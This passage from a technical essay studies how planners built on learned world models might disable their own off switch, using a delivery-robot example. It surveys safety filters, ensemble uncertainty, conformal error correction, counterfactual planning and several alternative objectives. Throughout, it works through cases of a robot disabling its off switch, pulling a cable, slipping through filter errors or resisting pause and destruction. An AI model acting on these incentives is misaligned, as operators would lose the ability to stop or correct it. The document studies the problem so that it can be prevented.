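The weak result from adding labels to the world model's training is tentative because it comes from one maze and one training run, with the labels at a single weight. A similar extra term greatly improved the cart encoders, though they received the physical state directly and not as an image. The maze result does show that training a world model with safety labels doesn't guarantee that its latent will keep information about the relevant object.

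### What the sensors do not show

A second encoder could recover the block because the block was in the image. But if two states produce the same sensor readings, every encoder gives them the same latent. A robot with a cut wire inside its stopping mechanism may produce the same readings as one whose mechanism works.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. A filter with a camera and a thermal sensor lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the camera failed to lift it in 85% of them.

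Accuracy figures understated the problem. A classifier using the camera's latents labelled 87% of cases correctly, compared with 97% for one using thermal images. By an information measure, however, the camera images removed an estimated 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while the thermal images removed 80%. Accuracy would be even more misleading for an off switch that works 999 times in 1,000, because a classifier that always predicts "working" would be 99.9% accurate.

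Their second task resembles an off switch more closely. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full, much as an operator may learn that a switch is broken only by using it. The camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that then caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake once in 50 trials.

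Kim and colleagues tried a different remedy on each task. For the wax, they trained a world model to predict thermal images from camera images, then ran it with the camera alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, because the model had learned that lifting prevents overheating. But it couldn't measure the temperature, so it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at much more variable temperatures. For the rice, they calibrated the camera-only filter and the filter with touch to let through about 12% of spills, and each let through 14%. The camera-only filter did this by blocking any action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more. It allowed only 18% of pours from an empty bottle, while the filter with touch allowed 60%.

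These results suggest that, for an off switch, adding a sensor is better than training a better encoder. But even a regular test signal can't show whether the next action will cut the radio link.

### When the reward registers the switch and the constraint does not

Leaving out the switch isn't always dangerous, because a planner can't choose a plan for the sake of an effect that is missing from its forecasts and scores. The cases below are inferences from the delivery example, not experimental results.

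Suppose a world model's latent state records the robot's position but nothing about the disable button. The direct route earns 43 points if nobody stops the robot, and the route over the button earns 39. If the model predicts a 50% chance of a stop on both routes, the expected returns are 21.5 and 19.5. If it predicts no stops, they are 43 and 39. The planner chooses the direct route in both cases, and the model gives it no incentive to interfere with the button. The robot might still press the button by accident if the button lay on the shortest route.

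The incentive can return through the value function *V*, the learned estimate of reward beyond the end of the simulation. *V* learns from the reward that past runs went on to collect. If runs over the button always ended in a delivery and runs on the direct route did so half the time, *V* will give higher values to positions along the button's route. *V* can do this without any representation of the button, as long as the two routes look different in the latent for long enough. If they merged before the tile where the operator stops robots, every position after that point would get the same value whichever way the robot had come.

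The planner chooses the route that crosses the button as soon as its estimated chance of a stop there falls below 1 − 21.5/39, or about 45%, compared with 50% on the direct route. The true chance is zero, so *V* has to capture only about a tenth of the button's effect to change the robot's choice. By contrast, a constraint with a 2% limit has to detect 98% of the individual cases.

The training data are also better for learning *V* than for learning the constraint, because every run records its reward. To label the switch as no longer working, somebody has to send a stop command after the robot's action and note the result. Without such labels, the constraint will accept every position on the button's route.

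| | Constraint registers the button's effect | Constraint does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Value registers it** | The planner scores the button route at 39 and the direct route at 21.5. The constraint rejects the button route, so the robot takes the direct one. | The robot takes the button route and disables its off switch. |
| **Value does not** | The robot takes the direct route. The constraint also prevents accidental presses. | The robot takes the direct route and presses the button only by accident. |

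An ordinary improvement in task performance can create the dangerous combination. Engineers might collect more runs, train *V* for longer or train the encoder to predict reward, without changing the constraint. A robot may have left its switch alone in last year's tests because its value function had not yet learned the difference between the routes. Those tests would then be weak evidence of how the new version behaves.

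### A separate encoder for oversight

The maze results suggest that the constraint should have its own encoder, trained on labels that record whether a stop command still works. The planner would keep its world model, but the constraint would no longer depend on what information that model retains.

Getting the labels is the main difficulty. A simulator labelled all 96,000 actions used to train the maze encoder, of which roughly 16,000 were unsafe. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used failure labels from simulators. To get labels for a warehouse robot, engineers would have to make it press buttons, pull out cables and drive out of radio range, and send a test command after each attempt.

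Staged examples include only the situations that someone thought to stage. In the maze experiment, the block could appear in any of the seven cells during training, so the test never included an unfamiliar kind of obstacle. An encoder trained on examples of pressed buttons probably won't retain information about a cable. If a filter has only position information, it might learn to reject any plan that enters the corridor around the button, which would protect the switch but also block every harmless trip through the corridor.

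One result offers some hope of covering more than the staged cases. Levy and colleagues found that an encoder trained to reconstruct only one picture could also learn to represent a second picture that the first helped to predict. An encoder trained to report whether test commands work might similarly learn to represent the cables and relays that determine whether they do. Those parts would still have to vary in the recordings. The experiment also used simple collages, a latent of three numbers and a single training run per setting.

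A separate safety encoder also needs its own dynamics model. Without one, it can judge the current image and the next action, but not later steps of a simulated plan, such as the eighth. Tabbara and colleagues found that adapting a pre-trained vision model to safety labels substantially improved collision avoidance but made the dynamics model unusable, because it had learned to predict the latents of the original vision model.

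Well-chosen labels can make up for part of this. In the maze, an action counted as unsafe if the ball could no longer brake in time to avoid a collision. For the lift to a basement without radio reception, engineers could send the test command a minute after the robot boards, so that boarding itself counts as unsafe.

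## Wrong predictions and a planner that searches for them

A world model can represent the off switch in its latent state and still mispredict how a plan will affect the switch. If it wrongly predicts that a stop command will keep working, any constraint that relies on that prediction accepts the plan. One such mistake may do no harm, because most plans never come near the switch. But a planner compares thousands of plans and carries out the one with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick plans for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

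### Where the errors come from

The most obvious cause of wrong predictions is a lack of data. If nobody pulled out a cable in the recordings, the model's forecast for that action is a guess. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model on video from 200 simulated control tasks and found that its errors concentrated in rarely visited situations. They call a plausible but false forecast a hallucination. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, a model may put the robot and the goal in the right places but reconstruct the walls of a different maze from its training data.

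In another kind of hallucination, the forecast hardly depends on the robot's action. A model with this fault would predict a working switch whether the robot walks past the disable button or presses it. Hansen and Wang detect the fault by shuffling the recorded actions and checking whether the prediction error rises. If the error barely changes, the model's predictions hardly depend on the actions. Designers could run the same test on only the few actions that affect the switch.

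More data of the same kind doesn't remove systematic bias. In Younger's experiments with learned barriers, the model overestimated future reward by about 2 points for every planner, as one would expect from a value estimate trained towards the better outcomes in its data. A model trained mostly on recordings made just after maintenance would likewise overestimate how reliably an off switch works.

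A model can also become wrong after training. If a technician moves the radio transmitter, a model that predicted radio range accurately last month is now wrong, even in places the robot visits every day.

Finally, errors grow along a plan because each forecast starts from the previous one. If each step adds a new position error of 1 cm and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the forecast can be off by 16 cm after 10 steps and by 57 cm after 20. Replanning helps because every new plan starts from a fresh observation. But errors still build up by the later steps of each new plan, and the planner needs those steps for early warning about the off switch.

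### Choosing among mistakes

Suppose the constraint wrongly passes one interfering plan in 1,000, and the planner tries 10,000 interfering plans whose errors are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

On average, ten get through. In the delivery example, the route over the disable button outscores the direct route by 17.5 points, so the planner chooses one of those ten.

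Most random plans don't interfere with anything, which lowers the risk. If only 1 in 100 does, 10,000 samples include about 100 interfering plans, and the chance that at least one passes the constraint is 9.5%. But the planner draws new samples for every decision, so after 30 decisions the chance is back up to 95%, if the errors are still independent.

The search then concentrates on the mistake. At a temperature of one point, MPPI gives a plan that scores 17.5 points below the best one about 0.00000003 times the best plan's weight, so a single wrongly passed plan with the top score outweighs 10,000 correctly passed plans with that lower score combined. CEM weights its elites equally and may take several rounds to concentrate on the mistake, depending on how many elites it keeps. In both cases, the next round samples near the wrongly passed plan. A network's errors usually change gradually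 between similar plans, so many of the new samples are likely to pass for the same wrong reason. An error that affected one plan in 1,000 at the start could affect most of the samples by the last round.

### When plans share an error

The figure of 99.995% depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that the 10,000 interfering plans fall into groups, and that the model is either right about a whole group or wrong about all of it, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong:

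| Number of groups | Chance that at least one plan gets through |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

A model that wrongly predicts that pressing the disable button is harmless will probably make the same mistake about every route over the button. The number of groups of plans that share a mistake may therefore be closer to the number of different ways to interfere than to the number of samples. If so, giving the planner more computing power would add less risk than giving the robot an arm that can reach cables, because the arm adds new ways to interfere.

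Shared errors are also worse because they repeat. If the model is wrong about the only group, all 10,000 plans pass, and they pass again at the next decision and in every other robot that runs the same model.

A shared error also affects a constraint differently from a score. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the cost that a planner computes for a plan *a* as

*c*(*a*) = *c*_real(*a*) + *ε*(*a*)

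where *c*_real is the cost of the real outcome and *ε* is the prediction error. If *ε* is the same for every plan, the ranking doesn't change and the planner makes the same choice. A constraint has no such protection, because it compares each plan with a fixed threshold. If every predicted value of a barrier function *h* is 0.5 too high, the ranking stays the same but every plan may go 0.5 further than the designers intended.

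The part of the error that varies between plans causes what statisticians call the optimizer's curse, in which the best-looking of many options is probably one that the estimates flatter. For *N* plans that are about equally good in reality, with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation *σ*, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about

*σ*√(2 ln *N*)

That is 3.4*σ* for 300 plans and 4.3*σ* for 9,000. The growth is slow, so if errors behaved like this, a somewhat larger safety margin would cover even a huge search. But a learned model can be accurate to a centimetre for nearly all plans and completely wrong about a few, so a larger margin might not be enough. The formula also assumes a fixed set of plans, whereas CEM keeps moving its samples towards the plans that scored well.

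### What larger searches do in practice

Jia and colleagues tested how often prediction errors mislead a real planner. They examined CEM's failures on simulated robot tasks with known solutions. If the model scored the known solution better than every plan CEM had tried, the search had caused the failure. Otherwise the scoring had caused it, because the model scored a failed plan at least as well as the known solution.

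Whether the search or the model was at fault depended on the task. In 17 of 20 failures at pushing a block with one model, CEM had missed a solution that would have scored better than the one it chose. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the known solution never scored better than CEM's candidates. When Jia and colleagues applied the scoring rule to images of what really happened in these tasks, it separated successes from failures well (an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance), but when they applied it to the model's predictions, it was hardly better than chance (0.54). In one case the model predicted that the door would open, but it stayed half open. Searching four times as hard improved the real outcome only where the search had been at fault.

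A wider search is therefore not always dangerous. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that both a wider search and more frequent replanning raised success using the same score. On a block-pushing task, one large search of 9,000 plans succeeded 67% of the time, against 36% for repeated small searches. But these experiments measured task success, and in block pushing a better score usually means a better real result. In the delivery example, a better score can mean a disabled off switch.

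Younger's results are the most direct challenge to the selection argument. More than nine in ten violations followed plans that the learned barrier had correctly flagged and that the robot carried out because it had no fallback. If planners mainly exploited wrong predictions, most violations should have followed plans that the barrier had wrongly passed. Unflagged violations in 720 episodes rose from 5 to 7 for MPPI and from 6 to 13 for CEM when the planners used 65,536 samples per round instead of 512. These increases fit the selection argument, but the counts are too small to rule out chance.

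The missing fallback therefore mattered more for that robot than wrong predictions did. But even a perfect fallback would have left an unflagged violation in roughly 1% to 2% of episodes. A planner that gains reward by disabling its off switch would probably find more of the barrier's mistakes.

### Staying near the training data

If a model is most reliable in situations like those in its training data, a planner could be restricted to such situations. The simplest version estimates how common each state-action pair is in the data, *P*(*s*, *a*), and rejects any pair whose estimate is below a cutoff *c*. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this can fail in the same way as a collision check that looks only one step ahead, because a common action may lead to a state from which every continuation is rare in the data.

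Their remedy is a function *G* that looks ahead:

*G*(*s*, *a*) = max{−log *P*(*s*, *a*), min over next actions of *G*(next state, next action)}

Since −log *P* is large for rare situations, *G* measures the most unfamiliar point the robot must pass through if it stays as close to the data as it can. *G* follows the same reachability recursion as the latent safety filter, with unfamiliarity in place of failure. The planner accepts only actions with *G* ≤ −log *c*. If *G* is correct, a robot that starts within this limit can stay within it forever.

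Suppose the lift goes down to a basement without radio reception. In the recordings, boarding the lift has a density of 0.05 and being in the basement has a density of 0.0001. The cutoff is 0.01, so a plain density check allows the robot to board. *G* gives boarding the same value as the basement, −log 0.0001 = 9.2, which is above the limit of −log 0.01 = 4.6, so the robot stays in the hall.

Kang and colleagues used *G* as a constraint in an MPC planner for a simulated one-legged hopper. With a loose cutoff, the hopper fell over because the planner exploited errors in the model. With a strict cutoff it stood still, and with an intermediate one it hopped to its target. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes the cutoff as a trade-off between protection against model error and freedom to do the task. A learned *G* also has errors away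 from the data, and the original paper notes that the model may still mispredict familiar situations.

Jia and colleagues' results show how much staying near the data can help. On new Metaworld tasks, they averaged the 30 recorded action sequences that best matched the start and the goal, then executed the average without using the model. This solved 127 of 168 tasks. Using the model to choose among recorded sequences solved at most 87.

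An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to list the ways of disabling an off switch. If nobody in the recordings ever disabled it, doing so is unfamiliar, and the planner rejects it. But this protection depends on how familiarity is measured. Walking over a button on the floor looks much like walking anywhere else, and a sequence of ordinary movements can have a result that never occurred in the data.

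### Treating disagreement as danger

Another way to detect unfamiliar situations is to train several networks on the same data and compare their predictions. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where each has to guess. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built this into a latent safety filter called UNISafe. They measure disagreement as

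*u* = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. The subtraction separates ignorance from ordinary randomness, as a case with two networks and an off switch shows:

| Chance of a working switch, network 1 | Network 2 | Disagreement *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

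In the top row, both networks predict even odds, so they agree. In the bottom row, both predict that the switch will work, so *u* is zero even if they are wrong.

UNISafe counts a predicted step as a failure if *u* exceeds a threshold, just as if the robot had dropped something. The safety value and the backup policy then learn to avoid both known failures and unfamiliar situations. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration on recorded trajectories. The guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes familiar steps for unfamiliar ones. It does not limit how many unfamiliar steps the filter misses, since by definition the calibration data contains none.

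In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without the top one falling off. The results cover 1,000 starting positions:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failures and slightly raised the success rate, though it overrode more than a third of the actions. When a real arm playing Jenga replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed, UNISafe also led to fewer collapses than the ordinary filter.

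In a test with a simulated car, the training data contained no trips into the forbidden area. When predicting such a trip, the model could have the car jump back to a familiar, safe place. A filter that checked only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar led to a safety value that recognised 56% of unsafe states. Using disagreement about the step from one state to the next raised this to 95%.

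Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that this pull towards the familiar can also hide errors from an ensemble. They trained a common type of world model on four simulated movement tasks and had it predict 50 steps ahead. When a forecast began in an unfamiliar state, the disagreement among five networks started high but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body position remained large. When a forecast began in a familiar state, the error also built up, but the disagreement stayed low throughout. The forecasts also systematically overestimated reward, apparently because the agent had performed well in most of the familiar states.

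If a plan begins by pulling out a cable, the forecast might be uncertain for a step or two and then return to predicting an ordinary warehouse with a working switch. A filter that checks every step could still catch the initial disagreement, which Berger and colleagues found informative about single steps. A filter that averages over the plan, or checks only the end, could miss it. None of these filters would catch an error that builds up gradually from a familiar start.

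Hansen and Wang propose three other warning signs that need no labels. The first decodes the predicted latent into an image, encodes that image again and measures how much the latent has changed. The second measures how much the prediction shifts while the model is computing it, and the third measures how much it varies with the random numbers used. Across 9,000 test sequences, each measure's correlation with forecast quality had an absolute value of about 0.80. Forecast quality here meant how closely the predicted images matched the real ones, so a wrong indicator light a few pixels in size would barely have affected it.

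Some methods try to repair the forecast as well. *MEND* (2026) finds the parts of a predicted latent that look wrong and moves only those parts towards values it treats as valid. *MEND* finds that large errors are concentrated in one part of the scene, which suits this kind of repair. But if every valid example has a working off switch, the repair might change a correct prediction that the switch is broken into a wrong prediction that it works.

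### Correcting from observed errors

The filter by Cao and Bansal, which becomes more cautious as observations depart from its predictions, relies on adaptive conformal inference. It measures how far the latent inferred from each new observation lies from the predicted one:

*e*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − predicted *z*ₜ‖

It keeps a radius *q*ₜ that should cover most of these errors. Let *β* be the share of errors that the designers allow to fall outside, *β*ₜ the current setting and *r* a step size. With missₜ = 1 if *e*ₜ > *q*ₜ and 0 otherwise, the update is

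*β*ₜ₊₁ = *β*ₜ + *r*(*β* − missₜ)

The new radius is the (1 − *β*ₜ₊₁) quantile of the errors so far, capped at a fixed maximum. The filter then takes the lowest safety value among all latents within that radius of its next prediction. If that value is too low, the backup policy takes over.

Cao and Bansal used *β* = 20% and *r* = 0.05. One miss lowers the setting from 20% to 16%, so the radius has to cover 84% of past errors instead of 80%. Five misses in a row bring the setting to zero, and the filter then uses the maximum radius. Their real robot makes 15 decisions per second, so this takes a third of a second. Each error that falls inside the radius raises the setting by one percentage point.

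Cao and Bansal tested the idea on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. The model had learned from 1,500 trips on normal ground, but the test included a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's ensemble made wrong predictions there, but its disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the area and stayed below the threshold until the crash. This makes sense because the pictures and steering commands were familiar and only the car's response to them was new. Another filter, which checks whether its safety value is consistent with the model's forecasts, also crashed. But the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered away in time.

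They then made 480 runs with a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The runs replayed recorded successes and failures under normal conditions, with a sudden violent throw, and with camera images that arrived ten steps late. Under normal conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures. UNISafe and the new filter handled the violent throw well, while the other two largely failed. With late images, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. This is good evidence that observed error reveals problems that disagreement misses, at least when the error appears before the damage.

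Without the maximum radius, the method guarantees that the share of misses over *T* steps differs from *β* by at most 17/*T* at these settings. After 1,000 steps, the share is therefore within 1.7 percentage points of 20%, however the world has changed. With the maximum radius and the settings used on the real arm, the limit rises to 45% plus 17/*T* and holds with only 75% probability. The guarantee covers only the size of the prediction errors, not the safety of the robot. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and provides no formal safety guarantee. They add that even the limit on errors may fail if the calibration data lacks the filter's recovery actions.

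### Errors that nobody gets to correct

A filter that learns from its errors helps only if it can correct itself before an error causes harm. The car on the slippery surface had several steps between its first surprising movement and the obstacle. Interference with an off switch may involve a single wrong prediction, and the filter's average accuracy over 1,000 steps can meet its target even if that prediction is one of the misses.

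If the error leaves no visible sign, as when the robot cuts a hidden wire, the filter might shrink its radius because the forecast appears accurate. Such an error would be survivable if the robot halted whenever a regular test signal failed, provided the halt didn't depend on the part that failed and nothing irreversible happened before the next test.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study learning when some mistakes are irreparable. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the aim is to maximise the product of these payoffs. They prove that in general an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for advice or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, an algorithm can ask less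 and less often and still do almost as well as the mentor.

The follow-up *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) recommends that agents recognise unfamiliar situations and ask a mentor for help, instead of trying an action to see what happens. The delivery robot's mentor would be its operator. This is sensible, but it requires the robot to identify unfamiliar situations accurately, which the confidently wrong ensemble failed to do. If the robot mistakes a changed warehouse for the old one, it has no reason to ask for help.

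### Staging the failures

Staged failures could train both the world model and a separate safety encoder. An independent circuit breaker that the robot cannot reach would let designers test real interference without losing control of the robot.

Even then, staged tests could be too rare in the training data to have much effect. One hundred tests of ten images each make up 0.005% of a training set of 20 million images, about the size Hansen and Wang used. They improved their forecasts by sampling equally from each task during training rather than from each image. If designers treated the switch tests as one task alongside the other 200, the tests' share would rise about a hundredfold, to 0.5%.

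What the robot does in the tests matters too. Hansen and Wang adapted their model to ten new tasks with 50 recordings of each and measured how well a CEM planner then performed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the new recordings | Planner's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| Robot doing nothing | 0.16 |
| Random actions | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen to expose hallucinations | 0.33 |
| Experts or human players | 0.36 |

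With only three test episodes per task, small differences mean little. Still, adding recordings of an idle robot seems to have been worse than adding none. Tests in which the robot waits while an engineer presses the switch may teach a model just as little about how the robot's actions affect the switch.

To expose hallucinations, Hansen and Wang had the program simulate many plans and carry out the one with the strongest warning sign. This uses the planner's tendency to find errors where finding them does no harm. For an off switch, designers could search for the errors that matter most by running the complete constrained planner in a simulator. Whenever it chose a plan that passed the constraint but disabled the switch, they would add the plan to the training data and start again. Nobody appears to have tried this. Disagreement among the networks would not be enough to guide the search,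 because it would miss errors that all the networks share.

Staged tests conflict with the rule about staying near the training data. Once the recordings include a hundred button presses, pressing a button is familiar, and a constraint based on familiarity alone might begin to allow it. Designers could label those recordings as failures and use a constraint that rejects both labelled failures and unfamiliar situations, as UNISafe does, or they could leave the tests out of the data that define what is familiar.

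Running the complete planner also gives a more accurate failure rate than testing the constraint on random plans, because the result includes the effect of selection. If 3,000 independent simulated deliveries produce no interference, the true rate in that simulator is below about 0.1% per delivery, with 95% confidence. This figure applies only to that combination of planner, model and constraint, so the engineers have to repeat the test after they retrain the model or enlarge the search.

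## Constraining the planner or changing what it wants

A constraint does not change a planner's scores. In the delivery example, the route over the disable button still scores 39 points, compared with 21.5 for the direct route. The search keeps favouring plans that use the button, so if the constraint wrongly allows one, the planner will choose it. Other designs are meant to remove this advantage by changing either the forecast the planner scores or the scoring function.

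### Planning as if the switch did nothing

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman has the agent plan in a model that deliberately differs from the real world. In this model, pressing the stop button does not stop the agent. The agent finds the best plan in the model and carries out the plan's first action in the real world. If someone presses the real button, a separate rule makes the agent do nothing from then on.

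For the delivery robot, this changes the ranking:

| Route | Score with the stop in the model | Score with the stop removed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 7 steps | 21.5 | 43 |
| Over the disable button, 11 steps | 39 | 39 |
| Detour around the operator's tile, 13 steps | 37 | 37 |

The planner now takes the direct route and leaves the button alone. In reality the operator still stops it half the time, so it earns 21.5 points on average, 17.5 fewer than it could get by disabling the switch.

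Removing the stop from the model also removes the planner's reason to take the detour. The working-switch and reachability constraints both allowed the detour, and a planner that could no longer press the button would have chosen it. Now every route longer than seven steps scores worse than the direct one, including routes that nobody thought to forbid. The direct route also keeps its 4-point lead over the button route whatever the parcel is worth. With a 500-point parcel, for example, the direct route scores 493 and the button route 489.

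The design also removes the incentive to seek shutdown. A robot stuck behind a locked door, losing a point per step, would gain from a shutdown that ended its losses. In the planning model a shutdown doesn't end them, so the robot has no reason to cause one.

### When the removal is incomplete

Suppose the edited model still predicts a stop on the direct route with probability *r*. As before, the button route scores higher once *r* exceeds about 9%, or 0.8% if the parcel is worth 500 points. Since the true probability is 50%, the edit has to remove at least 81% of the predicted stops, or more than 98% for the 500-point parcel. Partial removal therefore becomes less reliable as the parcel's value rises, while complete removal works at any value.

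Holtman's diagrams have a separate variable for the agent's operating mode, "go" or "stop", so it is easy to leave out of the planning model. A learned world model has no such labelled part, so its designers have to be careful about what they record to keep the stop out of the training data.

Holtman's agent stops by choosing a null action, so the recorded step is a null action followed by no movement, which is accurate and harmless. A robot's log might instead store the command its planner proposed. The model would then learn that "move forward" fails half the time on the operator's tile, and the incentive to avoid the tile would return. The same thing happens if the off switch cuts power to the motors while the software keeps recording "move forward". Cutting the power is a good way to build an off switch because it doesn't rely on the robot's software, but engineers then have to relabel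 or delete the steps recorded while the power was off.

Deleting whole runs that ended in a stop is riskier. If the operator stops the robot whenever a worker is in the corridor, the corridor is empty in every remaining run. The model would learn that workers are never there, even though the designers wanted it to ignore only the stop.

The incentive to avoid shutdown can also return if the value function learns from real runs, because half of the runs on the direct route ended early. The value function's training therefore has to ignore stops too, for example by using runs simulated in the edited model.

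The people in the planning model are harder to edit. An operator in the model who presses the button and sees the robot carry on may try something else, such as blocking its way. Holtman refers to earlier simulations in which the people in such a model physically attacked the agent because their controls did not work. If the delivery robot's model predicts a probability above 6/43 (about 14%) that the operator will physically stop it on the tile, the 13-step detour becomes the best plan again. Holtman also describes an agent that considers threatening people to make them help. Its model may predict that threats work better if the agent first blocks access to the button, because the people in the model still believe the button works.

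Even a perfect edit gives the agent no reason to protect the switch. Holtman describes a paperclip-making agent that dismantles its own control terminal for scrap metal, and proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a cheaper supply of metal nearby. Suppose that pulling out the switch's cable clears a doorway and shortens the delivery robot's trip to five steps. That plan scores 45 against 43, so the planner pulls out the cable. A constraint that covered the cable would have prevented this.

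### Objectives in order of priority

Nayebi leaves the forecast alone and changes the score, which becomes a weighted sum of five objectives:

1. Deference: +1 for asking a human before acting, −1 for acting without asking or for shutting itself off.
2. Switch access: a loss equal to any change in the predicted probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message to the human is true, −1 otherwise.
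4. Reversibility: a loss for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.
5. The task, with a reward between −*B* and *B*.

The weights *α*₁ to *α*₅ decrease down the list, with gaps large enough that no gain lower down can outweigh the loss from acting without permission. The limit *B* makes this possible. With *B* = 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy the conditions if every irreversible effect counts as the full loss of 1. Acting without permission then loses 14 points on the first objective, while the task can add at most 2.

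The fourth objective needs a minimum size of effect. If an irreversible action can register a loss as small as 0.01, *α*₄ must exceed 200 times *α*₅, and the weights above it must grow too. The second objective is also flawed. It measures any change in the switch's reliability, so repairing a faulty switch is penalized as much as damaging a good one.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that an optimal agent always asks first, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. With learning and planning errors, the probability of a failure is at most

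*C* × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where *C* depends on the gaps between the weights. For the weights above, *C* is about 2.3. If both errors are 0.01, on a scale where the task reward runs from −1 to 1, the bound is about 12%. That is a meaningful guarantee, although a weak one for an off switch.

The model error in this formula is the largest error in the total score over all possible histories, not the average. Suppose the world model doesn't register that pulling out a cable disables the switch. The second objective should then contribute −5, but the model predicts 0. An error of 5 makes the formula's limit on the probability about 47, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as one of data coverage and generalisation, which is accurate but does not solve the hardest part of the problem.

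The extension to many steps is much weaker. Its proof requires each safety margin to exceed everything the agent could gain or lose later, with future rewards shrinking by a factor *γ* per step. Nayebi puts the highest workable *γ* at 1/3 in the best case, but the conditions imply a lower figure. The fourth objective's margin is at most *α*₄, while the possible later gain or loss is at least

2 × (*α*₁ + *α*₂ + *α*₃ + *α*₄) × *γ*/(1 − *γ*)

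Each of the first three weights is larger than *α*₄, so this is more than 8*α*₄ × *γ*/(1 − *γ*). The margin can exceed it only if *γ* is below 1/9. A reward seven steps away then counts for less than a four-millionth of its value, so the delivery robot would have almost no reason to deliver anything. The bound also loosens quickly with time. At *γ* = 0.05 and seven steps, it multiplies the combined error by about 67 million, before including the factor for the margins. For larger values of *γ*, Nayebi relies on clipping the rewards.

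These proofs rely mainly on the deference objective. The robot leaves the switch alone because it never acts without permission, and the single-step proof assumes that waiting never disables the switch. That proof does not cover an operator who approves a step without realising that it will disable the switch. A planner that chooses an action every second would also need someone to approve one every second, and people who approve thousands of harmless steps tend to stop reading them.

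### Maximising human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, drop the task reward altogether. Their robot tries to increase people's power, which they define as the ability to attain many different goals. For each goal *g* that a person might have, let *C*_g be the probability that the person attains it, discounted for delay. With their preferred setting, the person's power is

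power = log₂ Σ *C*_g²

Someone who can reliably bring about any one of four outcomes has 2 bits of power, and someone who can choose among eight has 3 bits. Squaring favours reliable choices over gambles. The robot's objective combines power across people and over time, giving extra weight to people and periods with little power.

Heitzig and Potham then analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it until someone reverses the pause and one that destroys it. A working pause button raises the person's power by giving them another choice, but they lose the robot's help while it is paused. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot will keep the pause button enabled unless it expects people to use either button too often, or unless its help makes too large a difference to what they can do. For most settings it will disable the destroy button, because people would lose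 its help permanently if it were destroyed.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a working pause button adds 1 bit of power, that the robot's help adds 4 bits, and that the robot averages power over time. Enabling the button is worthwhile if the robot expects to spend less than a quarter of its time paused. If its help adds 10 bits, the limit falls to a tenth. The real objective gives extra weight to periods of low power, which should make the limits stricter. A more valuable parcel also made the limit stricter in the delivery example. The operator loses the button in both cases, although here the robot resists a pause because it is useful to people rather than because it has a parcel to deliver.

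So this objective can't replace an off-switch constraint. An operator may need to switch a robot off for good because it is faulty, and a faulty robot may well overestimate how much it helps. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to protect its own existence, and they leave open whether its occasional refusals to be paused or destroyed are undesirable. They also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when those beliefs would let them achieve more than true ones would.

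The objective also requires a more capable world model than the other designs do. The model has to predict what people would do for every goal they might have, including how often they make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. To limit the damage, their robot chooses actions at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the actions' value, much as MPPI weights its plans. This reduces the pressure to exploit model errors, but it also gives every available action some chance of being chosen, including disabling a shutdown button. Heitzig and Potham also mention using their measure as a constraint that human power must never fall below its starting level, but note that there may be no plan that satisfies it.

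| Design | What keeps the robot from interfering | What the world model has to get right | When interference returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | The program rejects the plan | Which plans affect the switch | The check wrongly passes a plan |
| Counterfactual planning | Interference gains nothing | Everything except the effect of a stop | Traces of the stop remain, or interference helps the task directly |
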